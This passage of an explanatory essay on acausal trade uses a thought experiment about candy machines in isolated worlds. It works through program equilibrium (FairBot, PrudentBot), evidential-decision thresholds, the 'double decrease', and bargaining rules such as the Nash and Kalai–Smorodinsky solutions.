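The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot keeps against a machine that always keeps because FairBot's proof search fails, and proving that a search fails requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot adds that assumption to its axioms for the second test.

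The simulating machine fails the second test. It trades 5 percent of the time even with a machine that always keeps, so Blue can't prove that the simulating machine would keep against it. Oesterheld adjusts PrudentBot to accept a partner that is likely enough to keep when it faces a machine that always keeps. If the required probability is 95 percent or lower, the two machines trade. He also proves that FairBot and the simulating machine trade with each other, so two machines can trade without using the same method.

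The table gives Blue's average total, assuming that FairBot and PrudentBot can search without limit and that PrudentBot includes Oesterheld's adjustment.

| Blue's program | Red always keeps | Red always trades | Red runs FairBot | Red runs PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 100 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Always trade | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Simulate, with a 5% chance of trading outright | 95 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
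| FairBot | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| PrudentBot | 100 | 400 | 300 | 300 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but the table leaves out some possible partners. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its partner would cooperate with a machine that always defects. A Blue that always trades gets 300 with a TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 100. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program can do best against every partner, because a partner could always reward or punish any feature of a program's code. They don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally.

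A more plausible threat to PrudentBot would be a "protector", a partner that trades only with machines that don't exploit unconditional givers. With a protector, PrudentBot would get 100 candies and FairBot would get 300. With an unconditional giver, PrudentBot gets 100 more than FairBot. PrudentBot would therefore average more candies than FairBot only if givers were more than twice as common as protectors.

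### Machines that have to stop searching

No one could build FairBot as described, because if no proof exists, a search through all possible proofs never ends and the machine never makes any candy. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none.

Löb's original theorem places no bound on the length of the proof, so the limit could easily have broken the argument. Critch proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that two limited FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough, even if their limits and code differ. If the limits are too small, both candy machines keep and get 100 each, so neither is worse off than if they hadn't tried to trade.

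If the limit on proof length is very small, a machine can't prove even obvious facts. Critch and colleagues consider a program whose only instruction is to defect. Ten characters aren't enough to write out a proof that it defects, but a billion, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty. Two FairBots need a more complicated proof, and Levine lists the size of the limit they need as an open problem. Searching also takes a lot of computation, because each extra character multiplies the number of possible texts. A machine that tried them in alphabetical order would find only very short proofs. Practical proof-finding software uses shortcuts, which the theorem allows.

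The theorem itself is now very secure. Duclaux and colleagues have written out the theory of these limited programs in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also prove that their system meets the efficiency conditions the argument needs, which earlier work had assumed.

Limited PrudentBots are harder to analyse. Each has to prove that the other would keep against a machine that always keeps, which means proving that a search of up to *k* characters fails. That proof may itself need more than *k* characters. The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this kind of problem by using stronger axioms, but Duclaux and colleagues explain that a limited one's only option is to search for longer. If both machines have the same limit for everything, whether they trade depends on an unsolved problem about how long it takes a system to prove that it has no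 short contradictions.

### Where could a description of Red come from?

All these programs take an accurate description of the partner's program as input. In the published games, the players give each other their programs. Barasz and colleagues call this "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most artificial feature of their set-up, and it is impossible between isolated worlds.

The exchange also gives players an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. If Blue's designer sent Red a program, changing the program would change what Red read and therefore what Red did, so even a designer who cared only about causal effects would send FairBot. But in isolated worlds, changing Blue's program has no effect on Red's description of it.

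Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem about games in which each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. If the players don't randomise between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. For the candy machines, that means both machines keep. A causal theorist will argue that every change Blue could make is of this kind, since Red will never see any of them. The reply is that Red's description of Blue is accurate, so if Blue had a different program, Red would have a different description, even though neither difference would cause the other. FairBot shows that two machines can base their choices on each other without an endless regress, provided that their descriptions are accurate, but it doesn't settle this dispute.

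Blue might have such a description because it is a copy of Red. If the worlds are quantum branches that split after someone wrote the program, or if one designer installed the same program in both, Blue can learn Red's program by reading its own. It still has to know that Red exists and shares its code. Even CliqueBot would work here, as long as the code refers to "my colour" rather than to blue or red.

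Machines that share only a general design have less information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this with eight programs, each of which receives partial information about which of the others it faces. A program cooperates if it is confident enough that its partner is one it would cooperate with. The researchers measure the information by the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that it removes. In one version, the programs require 80 percent confidence. When the information removes 47 percent of the uncertainty, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. Programs that require certainty need complete information to cooperate.

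Blue might also try to deduce Red's program from general principles, by asking what kind of machine would exist in a world like Red's. Rationality alone doesn't determine the program, because two programs that always keep are also in equilibrium. Natural selection, or something like it, might narrow the possibilities. In another experiment, Duclaux and colleagues let the same eight programs meet at random with full information, and made the programs that scored well more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5 percent of populations did. This gives Blue some reason to expect a FairBot or something similar, but only if Red comes from a world where programs competed and could read each other.

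Blue may not need all of Red's code, however. Critch's theorem covers every pair of programs that meet a condition he calls fairness. Roughly, a program is fair if finding a proof that its partner cooperates is enough to make it cooperate. If Blue is fair and can establish that Red is too, the same short proof based on Löb's theorem works whatever else Red's program contains. This helps when the machines are in isolated worlds, because Blue is more likely to work out one general feature of Red than every line of its program.

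Critch and colleagues also argue that proof can be more efficient than simulation. A simulating Blue has to run Red's whole program, including Red's simulations of Blue. A machine searching for proofs can skip this long chain of simulations by starting with statements that would resolve the circular dependence between the two predictions, such as "both machines trade".

Cooper and colleagues favour simulation because some programs are too opaque for proofs. If Red were a large neural network, it might be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it would do, but Blue could still run it. Opacity is also a problem for predicting Red from its general features, since a part that Blue didn't understand could make Red keep even if every other part looked fair. But simulation avoids these problems only if Blue has a complete copy of Red's program, which is the hardest thing to obtain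 from another world.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) has language models interpret another program's code without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85 percent on a test of reasoning about programs that play such games. A language model can handle code that defeats a proof search, but it makes mistakes, so a Blue that relied on one would lose FairBot's guarantee of never trading with a machine that keeps. Levine points to *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them and revises those probabilities as more proofs come in. A Blue that used it could act on how likely Red was to trade, without waiting for a proof.

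## How accurate must the predictions be, and what if the other machine may not exist?

If Blue can't prove what Red will do, it has to act on probabilities. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), its decision depends on the gap between *p*, the probability that Red trades if Blue trades, and *q*, the probability that Red trades if Blue keeps.

### How closely the choices must match

With the standard numbers, Blue should trade if *p* − *q* is greater than 1/3. Blue gives up 100 blue candies for certain by trading, so trading has to come with a large enough rise in the chance of getting 300. For a machine that can make *a* candies of its own colour or *b* of the other's, the condition is *p* − *q* > *a*/*b*.

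Suppose that Red matches Blue's choice with probability *c*, whichever choice Blue makes. Then *p* is *c* and *q* is 1 − *c*, so *c* must be more than 2/3 for trading to be the better choice, as in Lewis's formula. A *c* of 0.9 is well above this. If *c* is 0.6, trading is worth 180 and keeping is worth 220, so Blue should keep even though Red matches its choice more often than not.

A good record of predictions isn't enough. If 99 percent of machines like Blue keep, Red can be right 99 percent of the time by predicting "keep" without examining any of them. A Red that does this and always keeps gives Blue no reason to trade, because *p* and *q* are both zero.

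The kind of mistake Red makes also matters. A cautious Red might trade with only 40 percent of the machines that trade, and never with one that keeps. Trading is then worth 120 to Blue and keeping is worth 100, so Blue should trade. A generous Red might trade with every machine that trades, but also with 70 percent of those that keep. Blue gets far more candy from this Red, but it should keep, because keeping is worth 310 and trading is worth only 300.

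Blue may also be unsure whether its choice is linked to Red's at all. Jim Buhler analyses this kind of doubt in *Appendix*, a companion to a 2022 post on superrational cooperation. In his example, Alice thinks there is a probability α that her choice and Bob's are certain to match. Otherwise the choices are independent, and Bob cooperates with probability Γ. The probability that Bob cooperates is therefore α + Γ(1 − α) if Alice cooperates and Γ(1 − α) if she defects, a difference of α. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, in the same proportions as the candy totals, Alice should cooperate if α is above 1/3, whatever the value of Γ.

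Buhler shows that when the payoffs are additively separable, as plain candy counts are, the threshold doesn't depend on Γ, the probability that an unlinked Bob cooperates. But when Buhler raises the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 5, the threshold becomes (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3), which rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as Γ goes from 0 to 1. In candy terms, Blue would get a bonus of 100 for keeping while Red trades, so it would have to estimate how likely an unlinked Red was to trade.

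Trading only part of its material doesn't lower the threshold for Blue, because with constant yields, what it gives up and what it can expect in return shrink by the same proportion. If *p* − *q* is 0.2, Blue gives up 100 candies in a full trade and gets an expected 60 in return. If both machines would trade half their material instead, Blue gives up 50 and gets an expected 30.

### A partner that may not exist

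Now suppose that Red exists only with probability *e*. If it doesn't exist, nobody makes any blue candy in its world. Trading is then worth 300*ep* and keeping is worth 100 + 300*eq*, so the condition becomes:

*e*(*p* − *q*) > *a*/*b*

If *e* is 1/2, *p* − *q* must be more than 2/3, so *c* must be more than 5/6. If Red matches Blue 90 percent of the time, Blue should trade, because trading is worth 135 and keeping is worth 115. At 80 percent, trading is worth 120 and keeping is worth 130, so Blue should keep. If *e* is 1/3, the two options are worth the same even if Red always matches Blue. If *e* is lower than 1/3, Blue should always keep.

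Better yields allow for more doubt. The table assumes that a machine can make 100 candies of its own colour.

| Candies of the other colour | Chance of existence that a perfect match must exceed | Accuracy to exceed if Red certainly exists | Accuracy to exceed if *e* is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 91% | 95.5% | Impossible |
| 200 | 50% | 75% | Impossible |
| 300 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 55% | 60% |
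| 10,000 | 1% | 50.5% | 51% |

Doubt about whether Red exists and doubt about whether it is linked to Blue have the same effect, because the condition multiplies *e* by *p* − *q*. A perfectly linked Red with a 50 percent chance of existing gives Blue as much reason to trade as a Red that certainly exists but has a 50 percent chance of being unlinked. Treutlein finds the same equivalence in a model with many agents, where an agent that might not reason in the relevant way counts like one that is less likely to exist.

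Blue has to estimate *e* without any evidence from Red's world. The LessWrong wiki's *Acausal trade* suggests that a superintelligence might expect others to exist because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It also points out that people know there are others with similar goals and ways of thinking whom they have never met. The first argument gives Blue reason to expect other intelligent agents, but little evidence about which colour they want. The second supports expecting agents like Blue, which might well want blue candy too.

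Red's doubts about whether Blue exists also matter, and Blue can't remove them by announcing itself. Suppose Blue is certain that Red exists, but Red thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that Blue exists. Even if their choices match perfectly, a full swap would have Red give up 100 red candies for an expected 60, so Red keeps making red candy. Blue foresees this and keeps making blue candy. Both could still gain if Red used half its material for blue candy while Blue used all of its material for red candy. Red would then give up 50 red candies for an expected 60, and Blue would get 150 blue candies instead of 100.

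### The double decrease

With the standard numbers, Blue gives up a third of a blue candy for every red one it makes, so it trades everything when *e* is high enough and nothing otherwise. The response is more gradual if Blue gives up more for each further red candy. Suppose that it gives up almost nothing for the first red candy, half a blue candy for the fiftieth and a whole one for the hundredth. Making *x* red candies then means making *x*²/200 fewer blue ones. Red is in the same position, and the machines match each other perfectly.

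If both machines certainly exist, each should make 100 candies for the other. Blue gives up 50 blue candies and receives 100, so it gains 50. If each thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of existing, both should stop at 50 candies, because if each made one more, Blue would give up more than half a candy and expect only half a candy in return. At 50 candies, Blue gives up 12.5 and expects 25 in return, so its expected gain is 12.5, a quarter of what it gains when both certainly exist.

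A partner that is less likely to exist is less likely to deliver anything, and it also gives less if it does exist, because it is equally unsure that Blue exists. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease" in the series *Acausal trade*. In this example, each machine's expected gain is 50*e*² candies, where *e* is the probability that the other machine exists. If *e* is 10 percent, each machine makes only 10 candies for the other and expects to gain half a candy.

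The double decrease gets worse if agents trade only when the deal leaves them better off than not trading. Armstrong points out that some agents would otherwise have accepted a mixture of goals that left them slightly worse off. Without them, the remaining agents have less to gain and cut back in turn.

How fast the gain shrinks depends on how fast returns diminish. Treutlein models a very large population with two kinds of agent, each of which divides its resources between its own goal and the other kind's. Because the population is so large, an agent's own contribution hardly matters to it, but how likely it thinks any other agent is to be of the other kind does matter. The table shows the percentage gain over no trade, calculated from Treutlein's formulas. In the logarithmic cases, each agent has either 100 or a billion units of resources.

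| Chance that another agent is of the other kind | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units | Logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

When value grows with the square root of resources, the double decrease almost eliminates the gain once the other kind is rare. When value grows logarithmically and resources are plentiful, the gain falls much more slowly, because a small first portion of an agent's resources achieves most of what they could achieve for the other goal. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which reaching an agreement matters far more than getting a larger share.

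### Promises made before anyone exists

An agreement made before anyone knows which agents will exist would avoid the double decrease. Armstrong imagines disembodied negotiators, one for each utility function, bargaining before the universe begins. If Blue and Red are equally likely to exist, each would promise to make the full 100 candies for the other, however small that likelihood is. But once Blue knows that it exists and that Red has a 10 percent chance of existing too, keeping the promise would mean giving up 50 candies for an expected 10.

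The conflict is sharpest if only one of the machines can ever exist. Suppose a fair coin decides which one, and the standard numbers apply. Without an agreement, the expected number of blue candies before the toss is 50, because there is a 50 percent chance of a Blue that makes 100. If each machine promises to make the other's colour, the expected number rises to 150, and Red's expected gain is the same. But if the coin selects Blue and Blue keeps the promise, there will be no blue candies, because no Red exists to make them.

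Armstrong argues in another part of *Acausal trade* that Blue should not feel bound by the agreement. An agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem can profit by changing its decision rule beforehand, but no agent can change its rule before it exists. Once Blue exists, it can only lose by joining the agreement.

An updateless theorist could answer that Blue should follow the policy that looked best before the toss, whether or not Blue was there to choose it. Carlsmith was undecided on this same question of how far back an agent should go. Armstrong allows some exceptions. Blue might have reason to agree if it could be a simulation run during the negotiations, or if a network of other agents enforced the agreement. And if the world where the coin produced Red is real, and Blue cares about it, Blue has a partner and the case is ordinary acausal trade.

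### A partner whose colour is unknown

Even if Blue is certain that it has a partner, it may not know what the partner wants. Suppose Blue has exactly one partner, whose favourite colour is equally likely to be any of ten colours other than blue. Blue can make 300 candies in any one of these colours, with a 10 percent chance of picking the right one. The partner also has a 10 percent chance of guessing that Blue wants blue. If both guess, Blue can expect an average of 30 blue candies, fewer than the 100 it could have made itself.

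Instead of guessing one colour, Blue could make 30 candies in each of the ten colours. If its partner does the same, Blue gets 30 blue candies for certain, which is no better on average than guessing. With the standard numbers, trading is still better than keeping to its own colour if each machine is unsure between two colours, because Blue then gets an average of 150 blue candies instead of 100. With three possible colours the average is exactly 100, and with more than three it is lower.

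In a universe with enough machines, no machine has to find out what a particular partner wants, because many others will want whatever it makes. Suppose there are eleven million machines, with a million wanting each of eleven colours, and each can make 100 candies of its own colour or 300 of any other. If every machine makes its own colour, there will be 100 million candies of each colour. If each machine instead makes one of the other ten colours, chosen at random, there will be about 300 million of each.

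Blue also doesn't need a strong link with any one of them. Suppose Blue's trading makes each of the other machines that want blue 3 percentage points more likely to trade, and each machine that wants another colour 2 points more likely. About 30,000 more machines that want blue will then trade, so Blue loses 3 million blue candies. About 200,000 more of the others will trade too. A tenth of their candy will be blue, so Blue gains 6 million. The 100 candies Blue itself gives up hardly matter.

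Weak links are enough here because the gains and the losses both depend on them, so whether trading is worthwhile depends on how the two links compare. If the other machines became only half a percentage point more likely to trade, Blue would gain 1.5 million candies and lose 3 million. Treutlein likewise finds that unlinked agents make no difference in a large population if they are equally common among every kind of agent. But an agent may be more confident that those who share its values also share its way of reasoning, which gives it less reason to cooperate.

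The universe must also be large compared with the number of possible goals. If a million machines each want a different one of a billion possible shades, a shade chosen at random has only a one in a thousand chance of being wanted by any of them. Treutlein notes that when there are as many types of agent as there are agents, the situation may be more like one with only a few of each. An agent can then no longer treat its own loss as negligible.

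### Too many possible partners

So far, Blue has only had to consider a short list of colours. A real machine reasoning about other worlds would have to consider every kind of agent that might exist, with no description of any of them. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> possible programs just 1,000 bits long, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. No machine could examine more than a tiny fraction of these programs, let alone predict how each would respond to its choice. On this view, an example with two agents that know each other's designs is misleading because it leaves out the hard part, which is singling out a partner.

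Possible partners may also want opposite things. Red would reward Blue for making red candy, but another machine might want as little red candy as possible and reward Blue for making none. Suppose Red exists with probability 0.5, and this rival exists in a third world with probability 0.2. Each would make 300 blue candies if and only if Blue did what that machine wanted. Trading then has an expected value of 150 blue candies to Blue, while keeping is worth 160 (the 100 Blue makes itself plus an expected 60 from the rival). So a rival can prevent the trade even if it is less likely to exist than Red. If the two are equally likely to exist, their rewards cancel out, and Blue loses 100 candies by trading.

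The same difficulty arises for Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Many gods are possible, and some might punish belief in the others. Someone who considers only one god, or only Red, leaves out most of the possibilities they need to weigh.

According to the wiki, an agent like Blue can do favours for many possible partners and put more effort into those that are more likely to exist, so it doesn't need to single one out. In principle, this also deals with rivals, since Blue can take the reward it expects to gain from one machine and subtract the reward it expects to lose because of another. On the wiki's account, the favours given and received should balance well enough to benefit the traders, at least as they approach unlimited intelligence.

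Weighting by probability shows that trade is possible in principle, but Blue may gain very little, even if it spreads its effort across many possible partners. Suppose the trade-off worsens as in the double decrease, separately for each colour, and Blue expects one partner to exist on average. If there is one candidate and it certainly exists, Blue gains 50 candies. If there are ten candidates, each with a 10 percent chance of existing, Blue makes 10 candies for each and gains 5 in total. With a hundred candidates at 1 percent each, it gains half a candy. With the constant trade-off in the standard example, Blue should ignore any single candidate whose chance of existing is below a third.

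Blue might do better by dealing with broad classes of agent. According to the wiki, knowing that the other agent is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function and a use for resources can be enough. Treutlein's model also uses types rather than individuals, so an agent needs to know only how common each type is. Suppose Blue could make 150 candies in a design that all ten of its possible partners would count as their own colour, though Blue would not count it as blue. If the partner could do the same for a class that included Blue, each would get 150 candies instead of 100, without knowing the other's colour.

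This is a better answer, because some member of a class can be far more likely to exist than any particular member. But the broader design gives a lower yield, so *e*(*p* − *q*) now has to be more than 2/3. The members must also want something in common, which they won't if half want more candy and half want less. And Blue benefits only if its goal is typical enough for the others to provide for it, so if its goal is very unusual, it could serve the whole class and get nothing back.

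Blue can narrow the search most directly by considering copies of itself. It already has a full description of its own program, so it doesn't have to search through 10<sup>301</sup> possibilities to predict a copy. It also knows that at least one world has produced this program. For copies, *p* − *q* can be close to 1. A rival with an unrelated program affects the calculation only if Blue has some reason to think the rival responds to Blue's choice.

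The most predictable partners often have the least to offer. An exact copy of Blue also wants blue candy, so it has nothing to trade. Treutlein finds that the gains from trade shrink as an agent's own goal becomes stronger evidence that others share it, and that there are no gains if everyone has the same goal. Blue needs a partner that reasons as it does but wants something different.

A shared past could produce such a partner. Suppose a designer wrote one program and let a quantum measurement decide whether the machine would want blue or red candy, then set its yields to match. If every result occurs in its own branch, as Everett proposed, then Red exists, and Blue knows what Red wants and how it reasons. Blue's main remaining doubt is whether Everett was right. If their choices match perfectly and Blue cares equally about both branches, Blue should trade as long as it gives Everett's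 interpretation a probability of more than a third.

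## How could the machines settle on the same terms?

Even if Blue and Red both exist and predict each other perfectly, they still have to act on the same deal. So far, trading has mostly meant that a machine spends all its material on the other machine's colour, but it can also spend only a share. The shares that Blue and Red each spend on the other's colour are the *terms of exchange*. Many terms would leave both machines better off than making only their own candy, and the machines have opposite preferences among the best of them.

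### Why the even swap looks obvious

Suppose Blue uses a share *x* of its material to make red candy and Red uses a share *y* to make blue. With the standard numbers, Blue gives up 100*x* blue candies and gets 300*y* from Red, so it gains if *x* is less than 3*y*. Red gains if *y* is less than 3*x*. Both gain when *x*/*y* is between 1/3 and 3.

If Blue uses 40 percent of its material for red candy and Red uses all of its material for blue, Blue's total is 360 and Red's is 120. Each gets more than the 100 it would have without a deal, but Red would much prefer the even swap, which gives each of them 300.

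The even swap stands out because the machines' positions mirror each other. Any argument for giving Blue more is an equally good argument for giving Red more. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people who can't communicate pick the same option because it stands out. Such an option is now often called a *Schelling point*. According to *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), impartial rules for choosing among deals all select the same one when the players' positions are symmetric. Reasonable rules can conflict when the positions differ.

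### A richer world for Red

Suppose Red's world can yield 200 red candies or 600 blue ones, while Blue's can still yield 100 blue or 300 red. Without a deal, Blue gets 100 blue candies and Red gets 200 red ones.

If Blue spends all its material on red candy, *x* is 1, Blue's total is 600*y*, and Red's is 500 − 200*y*. Both gain if *y* is above 1/6, up to and including 1. Blue would like *y* to be 1, and Red would like it to be barely above 1/6.

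The simplest rule is to make as much candy as possible. The combined total is 500 + 400*y*, which is largest when *y* is 1. Blue then gets 600 and Red gets 300.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the deal that maximizes the product of the two machines' gains. Blue's gain is 600*y* − 100 and Red's is 300 − 200*y*. Their product is −120,000*y*² + 200,000*y* − 30,000, which peaks at *y* = 200,000/240,000, or 5/6. At that value, Blue gets 500 and Red gets about 333.

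The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1975) gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Blue could have at most 700 candies, if it made 100 blue ones itself and Red made another 600, which is a gain of 600. Red could have at most 500, a gain of 300. Blue should therefore gain twice as much as Red, so 600*y* − 100 = 2(300 − 200*y*), which gives *y* = 0.7. Blue gets 420 candies and Red gets 360. The answer is the same if we count only deals that the other machine would accept when working out the largest gains.

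Two other rules also sound fair. Each machine could gain the same number of candies, or each could multiply what it had by the same factor.

| Rule | Share Red spends on blue | Blue's total | Red's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest combined total | 1 | 600 | 300 |
| Nash | 5/6 | 500 | 333 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.7 | 420 | 360 |
| Equal gains | 1/2 | 300 | 400 |
| Equal percentage gains | 0.36 | 214 | 429 |

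*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four requirements that only the Nash solution meets. The solution can't be changed to help one player without hurting the other. It treats players in identical positions alike. It doesn't depend on the units in which each player measures utility, so Blue could count its candies in dozens without changing the answer. Removing options the players wouldn't have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

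The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't meet the last requirement. Suppose Red can't use the last sixth of its material for blue candy, so *y* can't exceed 5/6. The Nash solution is still 5/6. But the most Blue could get falls from 700 to 600, so under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, *y* drops from 0.7 to about 0.64 and Blue gets 386 candies instead of 420. Blue gets 34 fewer candies because Red lost an option that neither rule would have chosen. Supporters of the rule consider this fair because they think a player with better prospects should get more.

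Treutlein expects the Nash solution to be the better Schelling point for agents in separate worlds. Economists have derived it from several different sets of requirements and from models of haggling. In one such model, two impatient players take turns making offers, and their agreement approaches the Nash solution as the risk of a breakdown at each step approaches zero. Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival, but grants that Nash's fame and the solution's earlier publication may explain this. Blue can learn little about Red from the number of papers on Earth. A better argument is that multiplying two gains is simple, though maximizing the combined total is even simpler for machines that both count candies.

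### When the machines expect different rules

Under every rule in the table, Blue should spend everything on red candy, so the rules differ only in what Red should do. Blue still needs a conditional policy, and the condition must now specify how large a share from Red is enough.

Suppose Blue follows the Nash solution and trades only if Red spends at least 5/6 of its material on blue. Red follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and won't spend more than 0.7 of its material on blue. Blue's condition fails, so neither trades, and Blue ends up with 100 and Red with 200. If both had followed the same rule, whichever of the two it was, Blue would have got at least 420 and Red at least 333.

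Stastny and colleagues study a small game with the same difficulty. Two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky gives equal payoffs, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin that both can see. In the researchers' experiments with asymmetric games, learning algorithms that normally produce cooperation failed to do so when separately trained agents followed different rules. Agents that could switch between rules cooperated significantly more.

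However, flexibility can leave a machine open to exploitation. If Blue accepts any share from 0.7 upwards, a Red that knows this has no reason to offer 5/6. Stastny and colleagues regard the trade-off between cooperating reliably and avoiding exploitation as fundamental. In the series *Acausal trade*, Armstrong similarly expects agents with the broadest ideas of fairness to join the largest trading networks but gain less from each partner.

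Blue can be flexible without rewarding Red for demanding better terms. Under Blue's rule, Red should get 333 candies. If Red uses only 70 percent of its material to make blue candies, Blue can respond by using 90 percent of its own to make red ones. Red then gets 330, slightly less than under Blue's rule, so it gains nothing by offering less. Blue gets 430, far more than the 100 it would get by refusing to trade.

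Red can do the same and limit Blue to the 420 that Red's rule allows. If both machines set their shares this way, Blue uses 90 percent of its material to make red candy, and Red uses about 68 percent of its material to make blue candy. Blue gets 420 and Red gets 333, which is what each would get by accepting the other's rule. Both lose much less from the disagreement than they would from a failed deal.

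*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a related guarantee for programs that can read each other. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. They don't have to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni reports conditions under which each agent would choose a procedure that leaves every agent at least as well off as if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. For the candy machines, that again means at least 420 and 333. But each agent must be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, which would be hard for machines in isolated worlds.

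### One weighted sum for everyone

Oesterheld's 2017 paper proposes that all the cooperating agents adopt one compromise utility function, which each maximises in its own world, instead of negotiating over particular shares. He assumes that if every agent likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. By a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, the compromise must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. If the utility functions are additively separable, each agent can maximise its part of the sum without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

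Oesterheld argues that everyone should use the same weights, although he has no formal proof. Treutlein proves this for cases where the trade-off between goals changes smoothly. In the double-decrease example, a machine that makes *n* candies of the other's colour makes *n*²/200 fewer of its own. If both machines certainly exist and count the colours equally, each ends up with a net gain of 50 candies of its own colour. If each instead counts the other's colour at half the value of its own, each makes only 50 candies for the other and gives up 12.5 of its own, so its net gain is 37.5, which is 12.5 less than with equal weights.

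With constant yields, small differences in the weights may not matter. With the standard numbers, a machine makes only the other's colour as long as it gives that colour more than a third of the weight it gives its own.

The theorems don't determine what the weights should be. Multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 changes none of its choices, so those choices don't reveal a natural unit for its utility. But the multiplication gives that agent 100 times as much weight in a sum with other agents' utilities. Candy counts provide a common unit only because someone has decided that one blue candy should count as much as one red candy.

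One proposal is to rescale every utility function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who made such a deal with a beggar would devote half their fortune to the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Another is to give every function the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread. Oesterheld considers this promising because, under certain assumptions, it gives everyone equal voting power. But Treutlein constructs a case where one player can give up 1 unit to provide another with 3, while the other has nothing useful to offer back. Both functions already have the same variance, so the compromise requires the first player to make the gift, even though that player would do better to refuse the compromise.

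Constant yields cause a different problem. In the richer version of Red's world, for example, no weights single out the Nash solution. If a blue candy counts for more than a third of a red one but less than three red ones, maximising the sum means a full swap. If it counts for exactly a third, Red can make either colour without changing the sum, so the sum doesn't favour the Nash solution's 5/6 over any other share.

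If Red's world were richer still, with 400 red candies or 1,200 blue, a full swap would give Red only 300 red candies instead of 400. No choice of weights would reliably benefit both machines. Yet both would gain if Blue used all its material to make red candies and Red used a quarter of its material to make blue ones. Blue would then have 300 blue candies and Red would have 600 red ones. Oesterheld finds the same problem with three people who can send each other cake. Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the deal first and then working out which weights would support it.

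Oesterheld suggests that everyone should gain equally from the compromise. This at least ensures that everyone gains, but it leaves open what to measure the gains against, such as a world with no compromise or one where a single agent stays out. He also thinks that agents who contribute more resources should probably gain more.

The best weights can also depend on when the agents choose them. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will share the output of a machine that makes only one flavour of cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send an amount of cake to itself or 20 percent more to the other. If they choose before learning the flavour, equal weights send all the cake to whoever likes it more. If a portion is worth 2 in an agent's favourite flavour and 1 in the other, and both flavours are equally likely, each agent expects 2.2,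 compared with 1.5 if they don't cooperate.

When they learn that the flavour is vanilla, the strawberry lover would get nothing under the original weights, so it has reason to ask for new ones. But if both expected to revise the weights so that each sent its cake to the other, each would expect only 1.8 before learning the flavour. Oesterheld concludes that they should stick to the original weights. This again requires an updateless agent to keep a promise that has turned out badly for it.

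### Deals among many machines

With more than two machines, a machine can benefit from trade without receiving anything from the machine it helps. Blue might make red candy, Red might make green candy, and a third machine, Green, might make blue candy. This works for Blue if its own decision to trade is good evidence that Green will trade, even though Blue does nothing for Green. Oesterheld argues that an agent should help partners that can't help it back, because agents it can't help may be reasoning the same way about helping it.

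These wider deals may include a machine that contributes nothing. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players would have 3 units each without a deal, and the first two can get 5 each by cooperating with each other. The Nash solution for all three gives the third player about 5.7, although it does nothing for the others, and gives the first two about 4.3 each, so they would do better to leave the third out.

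Treutlein proves that, with additively separable utilities, there is always a division under which no group could make all its members better off by leaving. This assumes that the players outside the group may make compromises that are bad for it. If the outside players would instead go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no such division. For example, two players might serve a third player's interests by accident when they work separately, but stop doing so when they cooperate. The third would then want at least what it got when they worked separately, while the other two could do better without it.

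The rules also treat shared goals differently. Suppose two machines want blue candy, one wants red, and they have to divide a surplus that can go to either colour. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each colour. The Nash solution gives two thirds to blue, because it multiplies the gains of all three machines and blue candy benefits two of them. Treutlein considers the Nash split fairer, but to use it the machines also have to agree on how many of each kind there are.

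### Racing to commit

A machine might try to settle the terms by committing itself to them first. With the standard numbers, Blue could commit to spending 40 percent of its material on red, but only if Red spends everything on blue. A Red that takes this commitment as given will accept, since 120 candies are better than 100. Blue gets 360 instead of 300. Red can do the same, but if both commit to these harsh terms, neither condition can be met and both get 100.

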